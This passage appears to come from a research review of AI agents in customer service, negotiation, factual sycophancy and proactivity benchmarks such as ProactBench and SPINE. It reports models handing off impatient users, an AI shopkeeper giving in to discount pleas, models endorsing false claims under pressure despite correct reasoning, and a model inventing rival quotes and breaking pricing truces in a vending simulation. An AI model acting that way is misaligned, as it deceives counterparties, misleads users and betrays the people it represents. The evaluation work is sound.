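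The same simulator produced the training and test users, so the model may partly have learned that simulator's particular ways of being difficult. Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that such training carries over. They collected conversations between a stronger agent and emotional users, and kept those in which the agent succeeded before the user lost patience. Training Qwen3-8B on examples from four kinds of service raised its success rate on six other kinds from 16.5% to 20.7%. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from imitating a stronger agent.

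Their method also discourages questions, because repeated or unnecessary ones can make the user leave. Devanathan and colleagues' agents asked too little, but that finding concerns a different kind of question. Asking an irritated customer for a fare wastes their time because the agent can look it up, but only the customer knows which of two bookings they have in mind. A training signal based only on the user's patience could suppress both kinds of question, so it also needs a penalty for wrong guesses.

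### Handing over or hanging up

Agents sometimes deal with a difficult customer by getting rid of them. Shim and colleagues discovered this in a pilot, before they removed the transfer function from τ-bench. Each agent held 240 conversations with each kind of user, and these are the shares that ended with a transfer to a person:

| Users | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
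| Cooperative | 7.1% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| Asking for unavailable services | 24.2% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Impatient | 36.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

When GPT-4.1-mini could transfer users to human staff, it did so with more than a third of the impatient ones, although it could in principle have completed most of the tasks itself. Some companies might prefer this, since an angry customer may calm down faster with a person. But the main results come from tests without the transfer function, so they leave out one of the most common ways an agent fails in practice. GPT-4.1-mini's steady scores with impatient users would probably have been worse with the function in place.

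In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that these models could end conversations in its consumer chat products when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. The main reason was the models' possible welfare. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether they have any moral status but regards letting them leave potentially distressing conversations as an easy precaution. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who kept seeking harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it to.

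Anthropic instructs the models to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks them to. They must not end it if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Once a conversation is closed, the user can't send more messages in it but can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

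These conditions exclude nearly all the users in the service tests, who are rude because they want their train ticket. The threshold also seems high in practice. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke the model into ending the conversation, but it kept chatting.

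## Do models hold their ground when the user wants something different?

When negotiating, leading models usually respect a limit price stated in their instructions, but they give up much of what they could have gained. They are less reliable with facts, and many eventually endorse a false claim if the user keeps insisting on it. When Anthropic had a model run a small shop, customers talked it into discounts and free goods, and later improvements fixed only part of the problem.

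### What a negotiator needs

A negotiator needs a limit price, the worst price at which a deal is still better than no deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the sale of a house listed at $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, so any price in between benefits both. Neither knows the other's limit, so each has to estimate it from the other's offers and messages. A seller who realises that the buyer will pay up to $235,000 has little reason to settle for $226,000.

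A negotiator also needs a plan for making concessions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces such plans to a 1998 paper by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings. In one classic form, a buyer's offer is

offer = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × *t*^(1/*e*),

where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and *e* sets the pace. Suppose the buyer opens at $215,000. Halfway to the deadline, a buyer with *e* = 1 offers $225,000, a stubborn one with *e* = 0.5 offers $220,000, and a generous one with *e* = 2 offers about $229,000. Stubbornness can bring a better price, but the other side may walk away first.

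Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models play both sides of the house sale, 100 times each, and compared them with people from an earlier study. The median price among people was $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000, the seller's limit, so the seller gained nothing. Sellers played by three of the models often revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

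The researchers then varied how much time each side had and how good its alternatives were. When GPT-4o-mini had details of the house and its neighbours, its median price was still $225,000 in all six scenarios. The researchers also concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small models from one company, and tests of larger models suggest the opposite.

### Strong models reach deals but leave money behind

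*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each. A program set the opponent's prices based on a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a stance ranging from conciliatory to aggressive. GPT-5.2 only put the program's decisions into words. Because the researchers knew everything about the opponent, they could calculate how well an ideal strategy would have done.

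They measured the model's share of the gap between the two limits, counting a failed negotiation as 0. This is a cleaner measure than the sale-to-list ratio in the 2023 evaluation, which used the list price instead of the seller's true limit. A buyer who got the house for $228,000 would score (235 − 228) / (235 − 225) = 0.7. These are some of the results for negotiations in which a deal was possible:

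| Negotiator | Deals reached | Share of the gap | Compared with the ideal strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.69 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 0.62 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 67% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 | 22% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.39 | 43% |

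The fixed rule moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It beat GPT-4o-mini easily but lost to all the newer models. Doubao reached the most deals of any model but got one of the worst shares, so a high deal rate can mean that a model gives in.

In a third of the negotiations, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so no deal could satisfy both. The prompt stated the limit as a firm constraint. Twelve of the thirteen models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the other did so in about one case in 600.

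The models were much worse at estimating the opponent's position. Their estimates of its limit, urgency and stance didn't improve over ten rounds and sometimes got worse. Better estimates didn't necessarily help. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of its gap to the ideal strategy when given the correct probabilities for the opponent's traits, but closed the whole gap when given the actual traits. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either.

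Friendly or threatening language also made the models worse negotiators. All 13 got a smaller share of the gap when the opponent's messages reflected its true stance than when they gave little away, although the extra information should have helped. Zhang and colleagues found that the models conceded too much to warm opponents and reacted badly to pressure. The loss was at most 0.06 of the gap, and it shrank for all 11 models retested with real products and prices from Amazon.

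People may not do better than models overall. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in the same trading games. Both groups gained similar amounts, though the models traded more cautiously. Purpose-built statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, many of which the other players rejected.

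#### The opponent and the instructions matter too

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6%, and the strongest models in none.

Stronger models didn't always get the better deal, however. When models negotiated against others from the same company, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Against other companies' models, the strongest Qwen model kept only 27% as a seller, while Google's kept 48%, so a model that does well as a buyer may still do badly as a seller.

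Instructions had an even larger effect. The prompts told each agent how costly delay was, and these settings explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. Some of the models' apparent willingness to give in may therefore come from the prompt, which a company can change without retraining the model.

The largest tournament so far suggests that toughness alone is a poor strategy. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues asked people to write prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on the same model. By the final version, 286 entrants had produced 182,812 negotiations, according to Liang and Xu. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. More dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but created less total value for the two sides.

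MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt said that only winning mattered. Opponents often walked away, so it gained little. "Therapist 2.0" built rapport first, then used what it had learned to get as much as possible, and did well on every measure. The overall winner, NegoMate, set its goals and walk-away point before each negotiation and reached a deal in 81% of them.

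These comparisons are mostly correlations between prompts and results, and the scoring favored friendly agents because it included the opponent's satisfaction. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a smaller experiment in which Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees, found no clear benefit from requesting aggressive bargaining. Agents whose owners requested it didn't sell more items or pay less as buyers, and they didn't get significantly better prices as sellers once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices.

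### Project Vend: the shopkeeper who couldn't say no

In 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Employees messaged it on Slack, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

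Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. It also let people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up nearly all the customers. Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

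Some of Claudius's losses had nothing to do with pressure. It priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It was firmer about harmful requests, refusing to order sensitive items or explain how to make dangerous substances.

#### What changed in the second phase

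Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of December 2025 describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also prompted it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

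Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale than a discount. Seymour turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour.

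The checking procedure seems to have helped more, but Anthropic changed so much at once that the size of its effect is unclear. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Some found other tricks, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who tried both versions of the system, got free goods.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The procedure may have worked because it gave Claudius something to check before agreeing. Telling another copy of the same model to be strict did not change how that copy judged a plea for leniency.

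### Giving up a correct answer

Bargaining normally involves some concessions, but a model shouldn't change a factual answer just because the user insists. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) tested how long models stick to the facts under this kind of pressure. It used 100 questions that each assume something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who firmly believed the false claim and challenged the model's answers for up to 25 turns. For each challenge, it chose from 24 tactics, including appeals to emotion and to what "everybody knows".

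A model "collapsed" if it stated the false claim as a general truth. Partial concessions didn't count, but failing to give the correct answer in the first reply did. The results were:

| Model | Wrong from the start | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

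Even the most resistant model gave up most of its correct answers. Tang and colleagues emphasise that collapse rates rise as conversations get longer, but the rates could not have fallen, because each conversation ended at the first collapse and the model had no chance to correct itself. Few real users would argue about a subject such as traffic lights for 25 turns, so the figures for turn 5 are probably closer to ordinary use.

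Models can also give in immediately. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that accept images. The most effective kind of pressure, which the paper calls "statement", changed their answers 58% of the time in a single turn and 52% over several turns. Appeals to authority changed them 45% of the time in a single turn.

In *SPINE*, the models often gave in to the user even though their written reasoning still contained the right answer. This happened in 83% of the cases where Gemini and DeepSeek gave in, and in half of the Claude cases for which reasoning was available. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek held out for 11 turns before agreeing with the user. Its reasoning described the agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. Not knowing the right answer can't explain such cases, although a model's written reasoning may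 not fully reflect what determined its reply.

Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, 22% with plain disagreement and 20% with a faulty logical argument. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

### Do the two failures have the same cause?

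Training that rewards agreeable replies could explain why models lower prices and abandon facts. Emotional language seems to make them more likely to do either. Claudius did both. It lowered prices, and an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

Tang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. The experiment is stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of existing models, but it was about facts, not prices.

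Comparing the same model across tests weakens the case for a single cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed on 97 of the 100 factual questions, yet it never broke its price limit in 1,800 negotiations and got a larger share of the gains than GPT-5.5. One difference is that the negotiation prompt stated a firm limit, while *SPINE*'s prompt didn't tell models how to handle disagreement. Models also collapsed less often when *SPINE*'s simulated users pressed them to endorse stereotypes, with rates of 20% to 62% among the four commercial models. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to reject stereotypes but not to defend ordinary facts.

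Much of the weakness in bargaining also comes from a lack of skill. A model that can't act on an uncertain estimate of the buyer's limit will get a poor price even if it isn't agreeable. Agreeableness probably contributes to both weak bargaining and the failure to defend facts. A clear test would be to train a model to defend facts and then check whether it also bargains harder.

### When is conceding a failure?

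Claudius was instructed to make a profit, and by that standard it failed. But an assistant that serves the public arguably shouldn't get as much money as it can from every customer. It may know far more about bargaining than they do, and they may not realise they are losing. In Project Deal, sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by the weaker Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median item cost only $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint.

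Newer models show the opposite failure. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in Andon Labs' simulation of competing vending businesses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also invented rival quotes to pressure suppliers, broke 11 pricing truces and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less, according to Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, so a test that measured only profit would rank the more honest model lower.

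This defence of conceding covers only some of Claudius's behaviour. Refunding a faulty item is fair to the customer, and revealing a limit price is honest, although it may betray the person the agent represents. Giving discounts to whoever asks most often is harder to defend, because quieter customers pay more for the same goods. Selling a cube below cost by mistake isn't generous. The defence also doesn't excuse endorsing a false claim, which harms the user the model is trying to please.

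A fair evaluation would first check whether the agent kept to its employer's limits and rules, then measure how much of the available gain it secured without lying. It should also record what the other side got. Satisfaction ratings can't replace that record, since participants in Project Deal didn't notice when they got worse prices, but the ratings can still expose some abuses. The tournament agent that gained the most for itself tricked opponents into revealing their best offers, and their ratings put it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction.

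The measure should also distinguish a concession made for a good reason from one made under pressure. *SPINE* can't do this because its user is always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. One small model without chat training often repeated the same reply, and the judge counted this as holding firm whenever the reply was correct.

Paired tests, like those AGENTABSTAIN uses to test agents' decisions about when to act, would avoid this problem. In one version, a customer asks for 20% off a $15 item because the box is damaged, and the shop's policy allows it. In the other, the box is fine and the customer is asking for the discount for the fifth time. The agent would get credit only for granting the first request and declining the second. A factual test could likewise pair a user who repeats a mistake with one who corrects a mistake the model made.

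## Can proactivity be measured apart from general helpfulness?

Researchers can measure some proactivity separately from the abilities tested by exams and coding tasks, but they haven't shown that it is separate from general helpfulness in conversation. In the main study of this question, a model's scores on standard benchmarks were a poor predictor of how often it offered useful help after finishing a task. The two other kinds of proactivity in the study correlated with general ability, and a score that only tracked general ability would give developers no information beyond what existing tests provide.

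### What a valid test has to show

A test has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence of what its designers want to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study traits such as personality that nobody can measure directly. One way to check construct validity is to compare the test with others. A new arithmetic test should rank pupils much as other arithmetic tests do (convergent validity) and agree less closely with a spelling test (discriminant validity). If it agrees equally well with both kinds of test, it may only measure how good pupils are at taking tests.

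The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, *r*. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises.

Many benchmark designers skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition.

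*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks were about as similar to those from knowledge benchmarks as to one another. The ranking from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and we can't tell which from the score.

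The scoring method also predicted how well two benchmarks agreed. Whether both used an LLM judge was a better predictor than whether they covered the same subject. Two tests of "proactivity" could therefore agree mainly because their LLM judges give high scores to the same style of answer.

### How ProactBench works

ProactBench, which Harfi and colleagues released in May 2026, scores whether a model acts on needs that the user has implied but not stated. It has three kinds of opportunity:

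- **Emergent** opportunities come early in a conversation, and the model has to infer a need from one detail. The design review conversation described earlier is an example, because the coordinator's absence implies that somebody must take over the unfinished work.
- **Critical** opportunities require the model to combine details. One user is planning food for a two-night road trip and mentions ripe tomatoes and wilting lettuce at home. Qwen3.5-397B passed by pointing out that the vegetables wouldn't last until the user got back. Advice on using them up that ignored the trip would have earned partial credit.
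- **Recovery** opportunities come after the user has said that the task is done. One user has finished the paperwork for an art installation and plans to load the car after work. GPT-5.5 passed with a packing list based on equipment they had discussed earlier. Qwen3.5-397B failed because it only praised the plan and wished the user luck.

GPT-5.4 plays three roles in the benchmark. As planner, it has access to the user's background and hidden goal, decides which detail the user will reveal next, and chooses which turns to score. It also writes the criteria for a pass, partial credit or a fail before the assistant replies. As the user, it follows the planner's instructions to write messages in one of 24 styles, such as terse and blunt or chatty and emotional. As judge, it compares each reply with the criteria.

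The model being tested sees only the conversation, because if it could also see the criteria, the test would measure how well it follows instructions. The planner writes the criteria before seeing any reply, so it can't tailor them to one that merely sounds good.

The researchers generated a single set of 198 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, then had 16 models each write a new reply at the 624 scored turns. Every model therefore replied to the same conversation histories, but its new replies did not affect later turns.

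These are the pass rates for some of the models, which the researchers ran in April 2026:

| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
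| Llama-3.2-8B | 25.9% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the Recovery turns. Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse on these turns than the much older GPT-4o, although it beat GPT-4o on every standard benchmark in the comparison. Kimi K2.6 also came close to GPT-5.5 on two tests of programming and mathematics and beat it on a third.

#### How the models failed

Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079 Recovery failures from eight models. In 44%, the model signed off with a pleasantry that added nothing, such as "Have a great hike". In 45%, it repeated or reformatted work that the user had already accepted. Most of the rest were curt acknowledgements or generic suggestions, such as checking the weather forecast.

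Stronger models didn't all fail in the same way. Pleasantries made up 70% of GPT-4o's failures, while GPT-5.5 repeated finished work in 69% of its failures. Some of the smallest models also tended to repeat finished work.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. For 15 of the 16 models, the pass rate didn't clearly decline when the relevant detail had come up many turns earlier. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

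### Is Recovery really a separate skill?

ProactBench compares its scores with those from six standard benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, programming, mathematics and following instructions. The standard benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.83 on average. Emergent scores correlated with them at 0.80 and Critical scores at 0.86, so neither adds much to what the standard benchmarks already show. Recovery scores correlated with them at only 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.71.

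Scores on a typical standard benchmark account for about 69% of the variation in scores on another standard benchmark, but only about 26% of the variation in Recovery. These percentages are squared correlations, which measure how much of the variation in one score a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

Recovery also correlates somewhat more strongly with the other parts of ProactBench than with the standard benchmarks. In the published pass rates, its correlation is 0.63 with Emergent and 0.73 with Critical. This is weak evidence of convergent validity, because all three scores come from the same conversations and the same judge. But the judge alone can't explain why Recovery differs from the standard benchmarks, because Emergent and Critical use the same judge and correlate strongly with those benchmarks.

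#### Sixteen models are very few

The interval for Recovery is wide, and its upper end overlaps with the correlations among the standard benchmarks, which go as low as 0.64. Harfi and colleagues also report that none of Recovery's six separate correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence of independence, because with 16 models a correlation must be at least about 0.5 to count as significant even before correction.

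GPT-5.5 alone accounts for about half of the variation in Recovery pass rates, and leaving it out raises Recovery's correlation with Emergent from 0.63 to 0.72. The size of its lead depends partly on the judge, and the main correlations rely on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company. On a sample of 50 conversations scored with partial credit, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 points with Kimi K2.6.

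#### Low scores can hide a relationship

When nearly every model does badly, chance makes up more of the difference between them, and this weakens correlations. The standard correction is

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation between models that isn't due to chance. (This version treats the standard benchmarks as perfectly reliable.) If the 191 Recovery turns were independent of one another, the reliability would be about 0.94 and the correction would raise 0.51 only to 0.53.

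But the turns aren't independent, because the 198 conversations come from only 25 scenarios, each written in up to ten communication styles. In the extreme case where a model does equally well on every version of a scenario, the benchmark has only about 25 independent Recovery turns, which would make the reliability about 0.5 and the corrected correlation about 0.7. The true figure is probably in between, so Recovery may be less distinctive than a correlation of 0.51 would imply.

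#### The missing comparison

A bigger problem is that none of the six standard benchmarks measures general helpfulness in conversation. They have answers that a program can check, such as a multiple-choice letter or code that passes its tests. A model could be poor at mathematics and still be pleasant, attentive and useful to talk to. To show that Recovery differs from general helpfulness, researchers would have to compare it with ratings, preferably by people, of ordinary conversations.

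Harfi and colleagues checked whether Recovery simply measures how little a model flatters people with empty, agreeable replies. For eight models, they compared Recovery scores with the share of failures that were pleasantries or generic suggestions. The correlation was −0.27 (interval −0.89 to 0.53), and −0.71 (interval −1.00 to 0.07) after they adjusted for scores on a science benchmark.

They describe the two measures as "decoupled", but the adjusted result suggests a strong relationship. Eight models are too few to confirm it. Recovery may also partly measure the absence of empty politeness.

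### Do people want the extra help?

To find out whether people value what Recovery measures, Harfi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the Recovery turns again with the scoring criteria in its instructions. Eight people compared the new replies with the originals without knowing which was which. Leaving out two ties, they preferred the new reply in 80% of 144 comparisons. Even when the original had already passed, they preferred the new reply 70% of the time.

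This suggests that Gemini can offer such help but usually doesn't, just as models often could ask clarifying questions but didn't. If so, Recovery partly measures a habit that developers could change with a prompt or further training. That might explain why Recovery is only weakly linked to general ability, because two equally capable models can have very different habits. A low score would also be weak evidence of what a model could do if a developer asked it to offer such help.

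The study is weaker evidence that users want more initiative. It tested only one model, and raters chose which reply was "more helpful and proactive", so they could not report that a reply was more proactive but no more helpful. The benchmark needs to separate these two qualities. Gemini also received criteria specific to each conversation, which indicated what kind of suggestion would be useful there. A general instruction to be proactive might work less well.

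The raters were also reading other people's conversations, so they weren't held up by another checklist after saying they were finished. People who use proactive systems themselves sometimes object. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players disliked an AI helper that commented on their game without being asked. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several of them liked the helper's explanations when they asked for them. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites a study in which an assistant that chose when to interject made people more productive, but they preferred it only when its interjections were limited and spaced out.

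ProactBench can't detect this problem, because every scored turn contains something useful to add. Generic or invented suggestions fail, but no turn tests whether a model will say goodbye and stop when it has nothing useful to add. Other benchmarks test for unnecessary interventions. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) found that voice assistants often intervened when they shouldn't. In *ProACT* (2026), which covers group discussions, the agent chooses at each turn whether to speak, and silence is correct when the group is making progress.

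Safety researchers have dealt with a similar problem by testing both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on the first kind of test tended to do badly on the second, so neither kind alone can show whether a model has good judgement. ProactBench could likewise add turns where the best reply is a brief farewell, and score them separately.

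Harfi and colleagues say that models should learn when initiative is welcome, rather than become as proactive as possible. They also note that attitudes to unsolicited advice vary between cultures, while all their simulated users are American.

### One word for different abilities

Deng and colleagues counted clarifying questions as proactive in their 2023 evaluation. Harfi and colleagues exclude them because they consider a question about something the user has already mentioned to be reactive. If someone asks for a table at Luigi's, "Which Luigi's?" would probably get no credit on ProactBench, though it would be an exemplary answer in most research on clarification.

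The planner's instructions narrow the exclusion by letting a question pass if it explores an implication the user hasn't stated. In the design review conversation, "Who is covering for the coordinator this week?" could therefore count as proactive.

*π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants on long tasks, gives credit for well-aimed questions too. Its proactivity score is

(requirements met unprompted + requirements uncovered by asking) / all hidden requirements.

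Suppose a user has five unstated requirements. The agent meets two without being told, learns of a third by asking, and learns of the other two only when the user mentions them. Its proactivity score is 3/5, or 0.6. A separate score measures how completely it finished the work, so an agent that waits for the user to explain everything can score 1 for completeness and 0 for proactivity. Using two scores separates initiative from task success more directly than a correlation between benchmarks does, although a more capable agent will presumably still find more of the unstated requirements.

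These are some of the things that researchers count as proactive:

| Benchmark or study | What earns credit | Do questions to the user count? |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Clarifying, reaching a target topic, getting a good price | Yes |
| ProactBench | Meeting a need the user implied | Only about something the user hasn't mentioned |
| *π-Bench* | Meeting or uncovering hidden requirements | Yes, if well aimed |
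| ProactiveBench | Identifying what is in a picture, or asking for help to see it | Yes |
| *ProACT* | Helping a group that is stuck, and otherwise staying silent | Only if the group needs one |

In ProactiveBench, the test with images, De Min and colleagues define proactiveness unusually broadly, as either giving a correct answer or asking for help. A model that immediately recognises an object therefore counts as proactive without taking any initiative.

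Two proactivity scores may therefore measure entirely different things. In 2023, ChatGPT reached nearly every target in target-guided dialogue, while in 2026 the best model passed little more than a third of the Recovery turns. This doesn't mean models became less proactive. Steering a user toward a jazz festival earns no credit on ProactBench unless the user has some need for it, and none of the three 2023 tests would reward a timely packing list.

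Older research also covered what ProactBench measures, since the survey by Deng and colleagues counts volunteering useful information as one of several types of proactive dialogue. Wu and colleagues found a similar split among recent assistant benchmarks, some of which cover only actions while others cover both actions and questions.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state what their definition leaves out and measure each component separately. ProactBench does both. Reporting only an average would have obscured the difference between Recovery and the other two scores. Papers that report a single figure for "proactivity" would be easier to interpret if they named the behaviour they measured, such as "offers help after the task is done".

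### Scoring questions by what they uncover

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measures what information an agent looks for without being asked, and scores it without an LLM judge.

In their example, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 in the same material. She gives her name and postcode but doesn't remember her email address or order number. One agent asks for those two details sixteen times and never changes the boots. A better agent uses her name and postcode to find her account, finds the order there, and looks for size 8 boots in the same material.

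*Horizontal proactivity* means pursuing an unstated need that the agent can already identify, such as finding the account. *Vertical proactivity* means pursuing a need that only becomes clear from what the agent has just found. For example, the agent can't look for boots in the same material until it has seen the order.

The researchers represent each task as a "need graph", which lists the required pieces of evidence and shows which depend on others. They build the graphs from existing sets of multi-step questions that had already been broken down into steps. Each piece of evidence corresponds to a particular paragraph, so a program can check whether the agent's searches found that paragraph.

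The simplest score is coverage, the share of the required evidence found. Another gives more weight to evidence further along a chain:

depth-weighted recall = Σ *w_d* *C_d* / Σ *w_d*.

Here *C_d* is the share of evidence found at depth *d*, and the weights *w_d* are 0.5 at the start of a chain, then 1, 1.5 and 2. If a chain has three steps and the agent finds the first two, its coverage is 2/3, but its depth-weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / (0.5 + 1 + 1.5) = 0.5.

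Levy and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by trying several questions at the same point and favouring the one that led to more of the required evidence. They compared it with other models after the same number of questions, so that a model couldn't score higher just by asking more. The matched number depends on the opponent, so the trained model has two coverage scores for each question set:

| Question set | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | Trained Qwen3-8B |
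|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 78.3% | 89.5% | 77.8% | 84.8% |
| StrategyQA | 78.4% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.2% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 88.9% |

The trained model beat GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times larger, on two of the three sets, so the score doesn't simply follow model size. Ability still matters, since Claude Opus 5, with no special training, scored 2.9 points higher than the trained model on MuSiQue. The study compares only a few models and doesn't correlate coverage with other benchmarks, so it can't show whether coverage is distinct from general ability.

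Whether coverage measures proactivity is also debatable. The question sets were designed to test multi-step reasoning, and finding the right paragraphs might simply be called good research. As with BBQ, renaming a test doesn't guarantee that it measures something new. Finding more evidence also didn't detectably improve the final answers.

The best evidence that the score captures something useful comes from customer service. Levy and colleagues put the trained model, without further training, into an agent that served simulated customers. It completed 34% of 25 retail tasks, up from 13% before training. With a differently worded prompt, success rose from 12% to 32%. The trained model also used fewer questions, and more of them turned up the records it needed, but the number of follow-up messages from customers did not clearly change. The larger GPT-OSS-120B completed 17% and 19% of tasks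 with the two prompts, and its customers had to send more follow-up messages than the trained model's did. Levy and colleagues attribute that difference to the trained model finding more in the shop's records. In the clarification tests, by contrast, a model earns credit for asking the customer.

Unlike ProactBench, the need graph can also show when an agent should stop. On the MuSiQue development questions, the untrained model stopped at only 15% of the points where it already had all the evidence, while the trained model stopped at 43%. Levy and colleagues also criticise ProactBench for not checking whether a model could have identified a need from the original request or only from later information.

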